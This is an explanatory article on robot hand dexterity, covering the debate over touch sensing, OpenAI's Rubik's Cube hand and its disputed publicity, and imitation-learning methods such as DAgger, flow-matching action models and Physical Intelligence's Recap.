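The match experiment supports a weaker claim than the one Brooks needs. When a reader asked whether slow humanoids might still be useful, Brooks answered that he wasn't arguing about speed and that current approaches would not learn the tasks at all. But the woman in the experiment did light the match, though slowly. Another reader pointed out that she had learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingertips and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot that has never had touch can learn from the start to rely on something else.

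A third reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, yet lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks's reply, the best part of his case, is that she manages many things but her dexterity is very different from other people's. Someone without touch cannot reach into the inside pocket of a bag, recognize several objects they can't see and pull out the right one. More video would not help a robot do that, because a camera outside the bag can't record the objects inside.

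Brooks's argument from earlier successes is less convincing. Engineers prepared the signal in three earlier cases, but that doesn't mean a fourth must need the same kind of preparation, and cutting text into pieces is fairly minor preparation compared with imitating the visual system. Image models have since done well without most of the convolutional structure, given enough data. Brooks also admits that language models surprised nearly everyone, including him, by becoming fluent without any experience of the things they describe. Robot hands could bring a similar surprise if companies can overcome the shortage of physical data.

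The most direct test came from Holson, who works closely with Brooks and whose list of tasks Brooks had used in his essay. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson challenged roboticists with household tasks that he expected to require new techniques. He thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed a sense of force, and that using a key or turning a sock the right way out needed many fingers. Physical Intelligence then took on these challenges with two-jawed grippers.

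Holson wrote afterwards that he "was wrong on all those counts," in a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The company had done all those tasks with cameras and pincers. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do, and that he learned on a visit to the company that its robots had no force sensing.

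His concession goes a little too far if he means the tasks are solved, since the policies succeeded about half the time and the company calls its results "initial solutions". A sense of touch might well raise that success rate or make the robots faster. But if the tasks had required force sensing, the robots should have failed almost every time.

Cameras can stand in for touch here because a robot can often see what its push has done, for instance whether the peanut butter has spread or the smear has gone from the glass. The people who recorded the demonstrations presumably had to work by sight too, since the robots measured no forces. They would have found ways to do each task without relying on touch, and the policy then copied those.

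Other work suggests that touch helps when a robot has it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch used five tasks to test "touch dreaming", in which a policy learns to predict what the robot's hands will feel. They report a success rate 90.9% higher than the baseline's in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. Only the second would make a robot reliable enough to be much use. The study also suggests that researchers can already collect useful touch data.

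Brooks would probably welcome such results. He objects to learning from ordinary video alone, and he praises university work on touch. In one MIT project, the operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. The robot hand copies the operator's finger movements and records what it touches. The operator feels forces at the joints, but the glove does not stimulate the skin.

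Companies have also been moving in his direction. According to Robots and Startups, Figure's Helix 02 system, released a few months after his essay, uses touch sensors and palm cameras for its finer hand movements.

Boston Dynamics has taken a middle position. Pplware reports that the company values human demonstrations for teaching a robot the basic physics of handling things, but doesn't think gloves and similar devices capture the signals needed to control a dexterous hand at high speed. It trains its policies in simulation instead. Its first results on a physical hand used only motor measurements, not the pressure sensors in the skin. Brooks told a reader that motor sensing isn't enough and that some sensing has to be in the skin. He would be wrong if those policies could handle screws and connectors without skin sensors.

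### Hands and grippers on the same tasks

Ideally, a test of what fingers add would change only the hand. Researchers rarely do this, but Houssaini and colleagues did it in simulation. They tested a parallel-jaw gripper and the Allegro hand on the same five tasks with the same definitions of success. For each combination, they trained several kinds of policy on 50 human demonstrations and then ran 150 trials.

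The table shows the success rates for one of these, a diffusion policy, which learns to produce movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. The simulator gave it the exact positions of the objects, so errors in locating them can't explain its failures.

| Task | Gripper | Allegro hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 97% |
| Lift an object | 72% | 65% |
| Push an object | 63% | 68% |
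| Pick up and place | 65% | 67% |
| Stack objects | 16% | 9% |

Most of these differences are small. Houssaini and colleagues put the standard error of each figure at about four percentage points and warn against reading much into gaps of a few points. The ranking also depends on the policy method. With another method, the hand beat the gripper at picking up and placing by 76% to 64%. Only pushing gave a consistent result, with the hand ahead under all six combinations of method and input.

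This is mildly encouraging for robot hands, because a policy has to control far more joints with the Allegro than with a gripper, and people had expected that to make learning harder. But it is only a weak reason to buy a hand, since a gripper can do all five tasks and the hand's fingers mostly didn't help.

The researchers also tested six tasks that a simple gripper can't do because of its shape. The best policies moved a pan in 89% of trials, hung a mug on a rack in 82%, brought a drill to a target point in 50%, and placed several fruits in 27%. For the two hardest tasks, painting with a spray can and toasting bread, the researchers used the Sharpa Wave hand, which has 22 degrees of freedom. No policy sprayed successfully in more than 1% of trials, and none toasted bread in any trial.

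The hand did not cause the learned policies to fail. For each of these two tasks, they were trained on 200 successful runs that a scripted program produced with the same simulated hand. The hand could therefore make toast, even though the learned policies could not. In separate test runs of the diffusion policy, half of the spraying attempts failed at grasping the can, and 48% of the drilling attempts failed at the final alignment.

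The stacking results support the same conclusion. People steered both the gripper and the Allegro hand through 50 successful runs, but the best policies succeeded 16% of the time with the gripper and 9% with the Allegro hand. The dataset of human runs includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often people failed. Both the human and policy runs were simulated, so motors didn't overheat and the quality of touch depended on the simulator.

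### Telling the two limits apart

Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that dexterous hands have improved a lot in a few years, but that intelligence is still the bottleneck. He said robots could have chopped vegetables with simple grippers long ago if anyone had known how to control them. Hausman has a stake in this claim because his company develops robot intelligence, but the evidence supports him for chopping, stacking, drilling and most of Holson's tasks. A person or a scripted program has already done many of these jobs with existing hardware, while learned policies still fall short.

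He is less right about jobs that the hardware rules out. Physical Intelligence left two of Holson's hardest challenges undone because they were physically impossible for its robot, though it thought a metal tool would have been enough for one of them. Two rigid jaws can't turn a coin over within their grip without pressing it against something else, however good the policy is. Even a capable hand is a limit if it breaks after a week of factory work.

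Touch is harder to classify, because it matters only when the robot can't get the same information another way. Cameras often supply enough information for handling a visible key or a jar of peanut butter, but very little for reaching inside a bag. A remote operator who saw only the camera images would probably fail inside the bag too, even with an excellent mechanical hand.

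## What did the robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube show?

In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. The hand was a Shadow hand, a design that had been on sale since 2005. OpenAI pointed out in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) that only the software was new. The result therefore shows what an existing hand can do with better control.

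The hand is also the standard example of people mistaking a narrow skill for a general one. OpenAI presented the work as a foundation for general-purpose robots. According to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*, the Washington Post ran a headline saying that the hand had learned to solve the cube on its own, "Just Like A Human". But a conventional program had worked out the moves, and in the published tests the hand completed a full scramble in two of ten trials.

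### Practice in simulation

OpenAI's robotics team started with a plain block. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), they put it on the hand's upturned palm and had the fingers turn it to a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the computer set a new one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

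OpenAI trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy produces movements, a formula calculates a reward from the results, and the training program adjusts the policy to make high-reward movements more likely. This takes millions of samples, far too many for a physical hand that kept breaking down even during the tests, so all the training took place in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

About twelve times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block, along with the rotation still needed. It then chose one of 11 possible movements for each of the 20 joints it could drive. The reward at each step was

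r = d(before) − d(after)

where d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. Turning the block 0.1 radians closer earned 0.1 points, and turning it the same amount the wrong way lost 0.1. Reaching a target earned 5 more points, and dropping the block cost 20. Since no target is more than 3.14 radians away, one success could earn about 8 points at most, so a drop cost more than two successes could earn.

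This formula doesn't describe how to use fingers, and the team used no human demonstrations. The policy still learned several grasps that people use, as well as finger gaiting, in which some fingers hold the object while others move to a new position. For precise pinches, it tended to use the little finger, whereas people use the index or middle finger. This was a sensible choice for the Shadow hand, whose little finger has an extra joint.

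The team didn't use the hand's touch sensors because their readings also changed with temperature and air pressure, which was hard to simulate. Instead, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips with 16 cameras on a cage around the hand. The hand worked without touch sensing, but the cameras gave its controller far better information about the fingers than a robot in a kitchen would have.

### Varying the simulated world

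The simulated hand differed from the real one in many ways. For example, its motors turned the joints directly, while the real hand uses tendons. Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with this by training the policy in many slightly different simulations, a method called domain randomization.

At the start of each attempt, the program drew new physical properties at random. The masses of the block and the hand's parts ranged from half to one and a half times their measured values, friction could be up to 30% higher or lower, and the block could be up to 5% larger or smaller. The program also added delays, slack in the motors, small random pushes and moments when the tracking system lost a marker. A policy that works in all these simulations can't depend on one exact value of friction. If the real hand behaves roughly like one of the simulated hands, the policy has a good chance of working on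 it too.

The team did the same for appearance. A separate network estimated the block's position from three ordinary cameras, after training on computer-drawn images with varied lighting, colors, textures and camera angles. In OpenAI's later work on the Rubik's Cube, a network trained without such variation misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in real images. With variation, the errors were 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees in real images.

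Randomizing the simulation's physics increased the experience needed to learn to turn the block from about three simulated years to about 100. On OpenAI's computers, training time rose from an hour and a half to 50 hours.

Randomizing the simulation during training was worthwhile. In ten trials on the physical hand, the policy trained with all the variations reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without them. The randomized policy's median in simulation was 50, the maximum, so a large gap between simulation and reality remained.

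Memory also helped. Friction and weight stay the same throughout an attempt, so a policy that remembers the first few seconds can adjust to them. Policies without memory reached a median of only about three targets on the physical hand. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers correctly predicted from the policy's memory 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

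The skill didn't extend far beyond the block. The policy needed further training to turn an eight-sided prism, and then reached a median of five targets. It never managed more than a few rotations with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected this was because they had not varied the physics of rolling, or because balls are more sensitive to details they had not simulated, such as the screw holes in the hand.

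### Widening the variation automatically

A Rubik's Cube is much harder to simulate than a block because its 26 visible pieces rub, snap and jam against each other. OpenAI's policy had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017, but a year later the physical hand could still only handle a block. Manually choosing the ranges for randomizing the simulation's parameters was also slow. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it has trouble learning.

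Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, had the program set the ranges itself, a method they called automatic domain randomization. It works as follows:

1. Training begins in a single simulated world, with values measured on the real robot. Each property, such as the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, and at first the two are equal.
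2. The program picks one property, sets it to one of its limits and draws the others from their current ranges. It then counts how many targets the policy reaches.
3. After 240 such tests of the same limit, it averages the results. If the average is 20 or more, the limit moves outward a little and the range widens. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves back in.
4. The policy meanwhile continues to practise on worlds drawn from the current ranges.

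The simulated worlds therefore get stranger only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them. By the end of training, the cube could be from 49 to 66 millimetres wide, and gravity could range from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

The best evidence for the method comes from the block, where Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies for about two weeks with the same network and computing power. On the physical hand, the policy trained with manually set ranges reached a median of one target, while the one trained with automatic ranges reached 11.5. A policy that trained for much longer reached 42.

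The team also reran the original 2018 policy. Its median fell from 13 targets to two, presumably because the team had modified the hand and its surroundings over the past year, and training in many randomized simulations had not prepared the policy for those changes.

Accurate simulation still mattered. When the team modelled the hand's tendons better, the average number of turns on a simplified cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3. Training for the full cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and about 29,000 processor cores, and totalled roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

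### Ten trials with one scramble

The policy performed two moves, flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top and rotating the top face by a quarter turn. An existing program that uses Kociemba's algorithm supplied the solution, which the team broke down into flips and quarter turns.

For the tests, Akkaya and colleagues started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard for the fingers as solving it and easier to set up correctly. They used the same random sequence in every trial, generated with the World Cube Association's software. The sequence took 43 moves, consisting of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one move.

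Each row of the table gives the results of ten trials on the physical hand. In the first four rows, the cube contained sensors that reported how far each face had turned.

| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Average moves completed | Half the scramble (22 moves) | Full scramble (43 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
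| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The famous figures of 60% and 20% thus represent six and two successes out of ten trials. One trial that fell short of the full scramble ended at 42 moves, just one move away. With so few trials, the true success rate for the full scramble could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

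OpenAI told the public that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time for a "maximally difficult scramble". This description was too generous. Only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion positions need 26 quarter turns, the maximum. The test used an ordinary competition scramble that happened to contain 26 quarter turns, and the 60% figure is for stopping after 15 of those turns. For a properly scrambled cube, the success rate is probably much closer to 20% than to 60%.

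The hand was still good at single moves. Finishing 43 in a row 20% of the time means that each move succeeded about 96% of the time, if all moves were equally reliable. As in other long tasks, small failure rates added up. The hand was also slow. BBC News' *Robot hand solves Rubik's cube, but not the grand challenge* gives an average of around four minutes per solve. At the speeds in the paper, that roughly matches the 15-turn version, and the full scramble would take seven minutes.

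### The argument over "solving"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's post misleading and published a list of objections. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) describes the exchange that followed. Marcus considered the work impressive but wanted a title like "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism".

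Marcus's main objection was that the hand had not worked out how to solve the puzzle. This is true, but OpenAI had not hidden it. The post names Kociemba's algorithm and explains that the team concentrated on perception and dexterity because those were the hard parts for machines. Having the policy work out the moves as well would have shown nothing more about dexterity. The title and the publicity did invite the misunderstanding, though. Liang and Kurenkov note in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that OpenAI tended to share its work with journalists before most other researchers saw it. Some articles published the same day described the robot as approaching new tasks much as a human would. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but called the press releases "weapons-grade".

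The sensors inside the cube were a more serious issue. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied that the team also had results without them, but that these were weaker because the vision system was not good enough yet. Marcus wrote that the success rate on the full task without sensors was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published results support Marcus. With cameras alone, the hand completed the full scramble in none of ten trials, and the best trial ended after 31 of the 43 moves. Zaremba may have meant the half scramble, which the hand completed twice, or runs that OpenAI did not publish.

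Even on the cube without sensors, the team had cut a corner out of each center sticker so the cameras could tell the face's orientation, and motion capture still tracked the fingertips. Putting sensors in the cube was a reasonable way to test finger control separately from the cameras. But a robot meant to handle whatever it finds in a house can't rely on objects having built-in sensors.

Critics also pointed to the low success rate. OpenAI had rightly counted every drop and time-out as a failure. It added that the network could solve the cube from any position, so a person could put a dropped cube back in the hand and let it continue. That is a fair description of the policy, but the system would then need a person to recover from drops.

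I think the strongest objection is that the skill did not extend to other objects. *Cube Controversy*, a short account of the dispute, notes that after thousands of years of simulated training, the robot could do nothing except manipulate the puzzle. Akkaya and colleagues confirm in their paper that they trained each policy on only one task. OpenAI had shown that its training method was fairly general, since it worked for both a block and a Rubik's Cube, but each new object still needed its own simulation and training run.

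That was still an advance. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told MIT Technology Review, in *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, that she had been "kind of amazed" by the earlier result with the block. Few people had expected a policy trained only in simulation to control a hand this complicated.

### The glove and the toy giraffe

OpenAI's best reply to the criticism that the hand's ability was narrow was a set of tests in which people interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The training had included none of this. The hand kept flipping and turning the cube in every test, though OpenAI acknowledged that it did so less well than usual.

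Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes in these tests, so the tests show that the policy could continue but not how often it did. The tests support the claim that the policy tolerates physical changes it was not trained for. A glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, and a tied finger changes how the hand can move. But the object and the goal were the same throughout, so the tests don't show whether the hand could have done a different task, such as opening a jar.

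The team measured adaptation in simulation over 10,000 trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer and the times then fell again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never fully recovered. The timings included only trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise trials in the hardest simulated worlds would have dropped out early and the policy would have seemed to improve even if it hadn't.

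I think this is convincing evidence that the policy adjusted to its circumstances as it worked. OpenAI called this ability "emergent meta-learning", or learning to learn, and described it as an important prerequisite for general-purpose systems. The paper's definition is much narrower and covers only learning how the hand and cube respond to movement, such as whether this cube is bigger than most. A person who picks up an unfamiliar tool does that too, but also has to work out what the tool is for.

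### Teachers, students and the move away from cubes

Other laboratories took up the approach with faster simulators. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a cube-turning policy trained entirely in Isaac Gym, which runs on graphics processors. The reward formula penalized large actions, rapid changes in the joints' target positions and fast joint movements, to encourage smooth movement. Success in simulation still did not guarantee success on hardware. Abuelsamen describes the Faive Hand, a tendon-driven design whose cube-turning failed on the physical hand. Its makers blamed poor measurements of the joint angles, especially during contact.

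The usual method now has two stages. In the first, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning with information that only a simulator can provide, such as the object's exact position and speed, its weight, its friction and the forces at each contact. This makes the task easier to learn, but the teacher can't run on a real robot, which can't get most of that information.

In the second stage, a student policy learns to copy the teacher using only the information the robot will have, usually camera images and joint angles. In a common version, the student controls the simulated hand while the training program compares each of its movements with the one the teacher would have made. This gives the student a correction at every step, which is much more informative than a reward. Because the student controls the hand, it can also practise recovering from its own mistakes. But it can't copy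 decisions that depend on something it has no way to detect, so a student without touch may have to infer friction from how the object moves.

OpenAI had earlier used methods similar to both stages. In 2018 the team trained the policy alongside a second network that predicted future rewards, and gave that network exact simulator data that the policy did not receive. In 2019 the team used the copying procedure whenever it changed the design of its network, so it did not have to restart months of training.

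Abuelsamen's survey, a preprint from October 2026, covers 113 methods, of which 54 train by reinforcement learning in simulation and 23 train a student model to copy a teacher model. The field's growth has since shifted to learning from human demonstrations. In 2023, papers that used simulation training outnumbered those that used demonstrations by 13 to 4. In 2024, demonstrations were slightly ahead, and in 2025 they accounted for 22 of 34 papers.

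Turning an object in the hand has declined even faster as a research task. It was a task in 8 of the 11 papers from 2022 but only 3 of the 34 from 2025. Over the same period, papers on using tools and other objects for their intended purpose rose from 2 to 15, and papers on coordinating two hands rose from 1 to 16. The Rubik's Cube still makes an impressive demonstration, and the company Genesis AI used one for this in 2026.

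These counts come from one independent researcher, and some of the yearly totals are small. They also measure what researchers chose to publish, not what works best. Still, a few misclassified papers couldn't explain a fall from 8 in 11 to 3 in 34. One likely reason for the fall is that the newer tasks, unlike the cube, require a grip that suits the object's use. For example, a hand can hold a hammer firmly by the head, but it has to hold the handle to drive a nail.

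## How do robots learn many manual tasks from human demonstrations?

OpenAI's cube policy needed its own simulation and months of training, and it could handle only one object. Learning from human demonstrations makes a new task much easier to add, because engineers mostly need to record people doing it. But a policy that copies people can fail badly in situations unlike the ones they recorded, and recordings of physical work are scarce. Much of what robotics companies have tried since 2024 is meant to fix one of these problems.

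### Why small errors grow

A demonstration pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with the movement the operator had it make. In imitation learning, a training program adjusts the policy until it produces much the same movements from the same sensor readings. The simplest version, behavior cloning, looks for the policy π with the lowest average error

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the situations the expert encountered

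where ℓ(s, π) measures how far the policy's action in situation s departs from the expert's. This requires no reward formula, no simulator and no equations of contact.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a low average error in the situations the expert encountered can be misleading. Once the robot is running, its own movements determine what it encounters next. Suppose every demonstration brings the gripper straight down over a mug. If the robot drifts a centimetre to the left, its camera shows a view that appears in no recording. Its next movement is then less accurate, and it drifts further.

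The classic bound on this effect grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while in familiar situations. The chance of any mistake during the task is at most Tε. In the worst case, that mistake leaves the robot in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, where it gets up to T steps wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T × Tε, or T²ε.

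A robot given 50 commands a second receives 1,000 during a 20-second task. With an error rate of one in 100,000 commands, it would average 0.01 mistakes per task if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, but the upper bound is 10. For a task twice as long, the upper bound is 40.

Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems, a learner's total error does grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. Mistakes are easier to recover from in many household tasks. A robot that nudges a mug can usually still pick it up if its training data shows what to do next.

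Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a way to get such data. Like the student policies that learn from a teacher in simulation, the policy performs the task itself while an expert supplies the correct actions. DAgger then retrains the policy on the old and new examples together. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the task's length, as long as the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. That condition matters because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that consulting the expert brings no improvement over plain copying in the worst case. Many experimenters have found DAgger helpful, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that the benefit may have causes other than task length.

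### Predicting a second of movement at a time

Most recent policies predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, instead of one movement at a time. Physical Intelligence's π0, the general-purpose policy from 2024, predicts 50 movements at once, which is one second of motion at its top rate. A 20-second task takes 20 predictions instead of 1,000, so the policy has fewer chances to make an error. Abuelsamen traces the idea to a system that succeeded 80 to 90% of the time on fine two-handed tasks after training on about 50 demonstrations of each.

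But a robot working through a chunk does not respond to anything new, so many systems discard part of each chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a very large robot model. In one benchmark, the robot executes eight of the 16 predicted movements before the model predicts again. In another, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause.

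### Inside a vision-language-action model

π0 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. It starts from PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters that has already learned from the Internet how words relate to pictures. It can therefore connect the word "mug" with the right object before it has seen any robot data, but it can output only text.

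Physical Intelligence added a second network with 300 million parameters, the action expert, to PaliGemma so that the model could produce movements. For each chunk of movements, the model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. PaliGemma processes the images and text, and the action expert uses the result to compute the movements.

The action expert must learn from demonstrators who do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them steer the gripper around the left side of a bottle and half around the right. A policy that minimises its squared distance from the demonstrations will predict the average, which goes straight into the bottle. π0 avoids this with flow matching, a variant of diffusion that converts random numbers, in small steps, into a movement.

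During training, the program mixes a demonstrated chunk A with a chunk of random noise z:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)z

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The action expert receives the mixture together with the observation o, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Its prediction v has to minimise

L = E‖v(A(τ), o) − (A − z)‖²

(Physical Intelligence's paper prints the target as z − A, but its procedure for generating movements only works with A − z, the form in *ScaleVLA*.)

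If the demonstrator turned a joint by 10 degrees and the noise value is −2, the direction from noise to demonstration is 12. The halfway mixture is 4, and from there the action expert should still predict 12. On the robot, π0 starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, adding a tenth of the predicted direction each time. If it starts at −2 and predicts 12 at every step, it arrives at 10 degrees. In the bottle example, the starting noise determines whether the gripper goes left or right, and few starting points lead through the middle.

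### Broad training, then practice on one task

Physical Intelligence first trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of its own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks and seven robot set-ups, plus a public collection with data from 22 robots. This pretraining gave the model a rudimentary ability to do many tasks. For harder jobs such as laundry, the company fine-tuned it on a smaller set of carefully chosen demonstrations.

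Training in two stages addresses the problem of unfamiliar states. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them doesn't learn how to recover. The larger, messier dataset contains mistakes and recoveries, but a policy trained only on it is slow and unreliable. A policy trained on both should usually imitate the good demonstrations and use what it learned from the recoveries when something goes wrong.

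In Physical Intelligence's own comparison on five tasks, such as clearing a table and bagging groceries, π0 averaged 0.88 out of 1, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. A smaller version without the image-and-text pretraining averaged 0.31. The company attributes the gap to the full-size design combined with that pretraining, but the comparison can't separate their effects because the smaller model also had only about a seventh as many parameters. OpenVLA, an earlier model from other researchers, scored zero on all five tasks after training on the same mix of robots, though a version trained for one robot alone scored 0.34 on the easiest task.

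Later versions kept the same basic design. π0.6, from 2025, uses a 4-billion-parameter image-and-text model and an action expert almost three times as large as before. It first writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then predicts a chunk of movements to match. During training, its developers stop the action expert's errors from altering the image-and-text model, which might otherwise lose some of what it learned from the Internet. *ScaleVLA* goes further and trains only the action module, leaving the image-and-text model unchanged. π0 used only inputs from the present moment. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

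### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and people steering a robot remotely are often slow. It also gets no practice at fixing the particular mistakes it makes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning on real robots to address both problems. Their method, Recap, has four steps:

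1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict, from what the robot observes, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
3. The program compares these predictions over time to judge the movements in between. If the network predicts 200 remaining steps at one moment and 120 after 50 more steps, the robot has done 30 steps better than expected.
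4. The program labels each movement "positive" or "negative" by this measure, always counting human corrections as positive. It retrains the policy on all the movements with the label as an extra input. At work, the robot runs with the label set to "positive".

The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them. When the team used two standard reinforcement-learning methods to train policies on the same T-shirt data, both policies folded far fewer items per hour.

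The company tested Recap on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes, using a robot with two arms and parallel-jaw grippers. For espresso and the most varied laundry task, adding the robot's own attempts to the training data more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded in about 90% or more of trials on every task except the varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts. A double espresso counted as a success only if it was ready within 200 seconds, with no spilled coffee or dropped parts. The robot also made coffee for 13 hours straight.

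These gains took a lot of practice. Each round of practice on the boxes consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

The highest figure, a 97% success rate, comes from a narrower test. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centered and facing up, and it reached this rate after two rounds of 600 attempts. Every trial used the same orange T-shirt, laid flat in the same position, from which the earlier policy often got the fold wrong. The result is good evidence that practice can remove a specific mistake, but it doesn't measure how reliably the robot folds laundry in general.

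Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system still depends on people to label attempts, step in and reset the scene. They also fine-tuned a specialist policy for each task. Recap may therefore make robots reliable one job at a time. That would be commercially valuable, but the reliability figures do not apply to new jobs.

### The Robot Olympics

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested how easily its broadly trained model could learn tasks chosen by an outsider, Benjie Holson. His household challenges come in five categories, each with bronze, silver and gold tasks. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task it attempted, and says this mostly meant collecting data, with under nine hours of it for most tasks.

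| Category | Hardest task the robot completed | Harder task it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | None |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out | Turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it |
| Tool use | Using a key | None |
| Fingertips | Picking up mock dog mess with a bag | Peeling an orange without a tool |
| Wet and slippery | Washing a greasy pan | None |

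Physical Intelligence thus claimed gold in three categories and silver in two. The robot's gripper was too wide for the shirt sleeve. The robot peeled an orange with a metal tool, but the company did not count this because it broke the rules. It also made a peanut butter sandwich, a silver task that the company considers harder than the key task because using the knife requires delicate control of force.

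The conditions differed slightly from Holson's. Some of the robots were stationary, although he had intended the tasks for mobile robots, and the robot that used the key picked it up from a table instead of taking it from a person. Neither change seems to have made the challenges much easier.

The company's policies averaged 52% success and 72% task progress, against no successes and 9% progress for the image-and-text model without robot pretraining.

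This comparison isolates the value of the earlier robot data. Both models had learned from pictures and text, and both received demonstrations of the tasks, but only one had already learned to control robots. For the other, learning what a key looks like and training on a few hours of demonstrations were not enough. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result doesn't show which part of the pretraining helped. It could have been the number of hours, the variety of tasks, or earlier practice at something close to the test, such as wiping or folding. The result also doesn't show how many extra demonstrations the other model would have needed to catch up.

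The company ran and scored the test itself. The average also doesn't show how successes were spread across tasks, since a robot that always opens the door and never washes the pan would average 50% on the two. The company says that the policies were often inconsistent and that it had not tried everything that might raise the success rate, such as Recap-style training. The 52% success rate is therefore better evidence of fast learning than of reliability.

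### The shortage of physical data

If earlier robot data matters this much, it makes sense to collect more of it. Language models learned from trillions of words on the Internet, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words. The 10,000 hours of demonstrations used to train π0 add up to a little over one year. Hours of reading and hours of handling objects aren't equivalent, but the gap is too large for a few more robots to close.

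Collecting demonstrations by steering robots remotely is slow. Abuelsamen cites timings by Qiu and colleagues in which a person grasped an object in 3.8 seconds by hand but needed 19.7 seconds through a humanoid robot. Pouring took 4.8 seconds by hand and 37.3 seconds through the robot. Qiu and colleagues attributed the difference to delays in translating the person's movements and to the limited reach of the robot's arm, not to its hand.

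Some companies therefore record people doing tasks without a robot. Generalist AI, a Californian start-up, has workers wear pincers that capture their movements and what they see. The pincers resemble a gripper, so the recordings should be fairly easy to use on a robot with one, but they can't show how a person would have used all five fingers.

Head-mounted cameras can record a person's fingers on video. *EgoDex* (2025) introduced a dataset that pairs such video with the three-dimensional position of every finger joint, measured by the headset. *EgoDex* calls this data "passively scalable" because people could produce it while going about their work. There is far more ordinary Internet video, but it lacks these precise measurements.

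Human demonstrations are hard to transfer to robots because human and robot hands differ. Software has to convert the person's finger positions into joint angles that the robot can reach, and small errors can make a fingertip miss the object or end up inside it. In tests of the OKAMI system, which Abuelsamen surveys, removing the conversion of human body and hand movements lowered the success rate by 42 to 82 percentage points. But closer copying doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues copied only the wrist and used reinforcement learning to find the finger movements. Adding a reward for matching the person's fingertips made the results worse.

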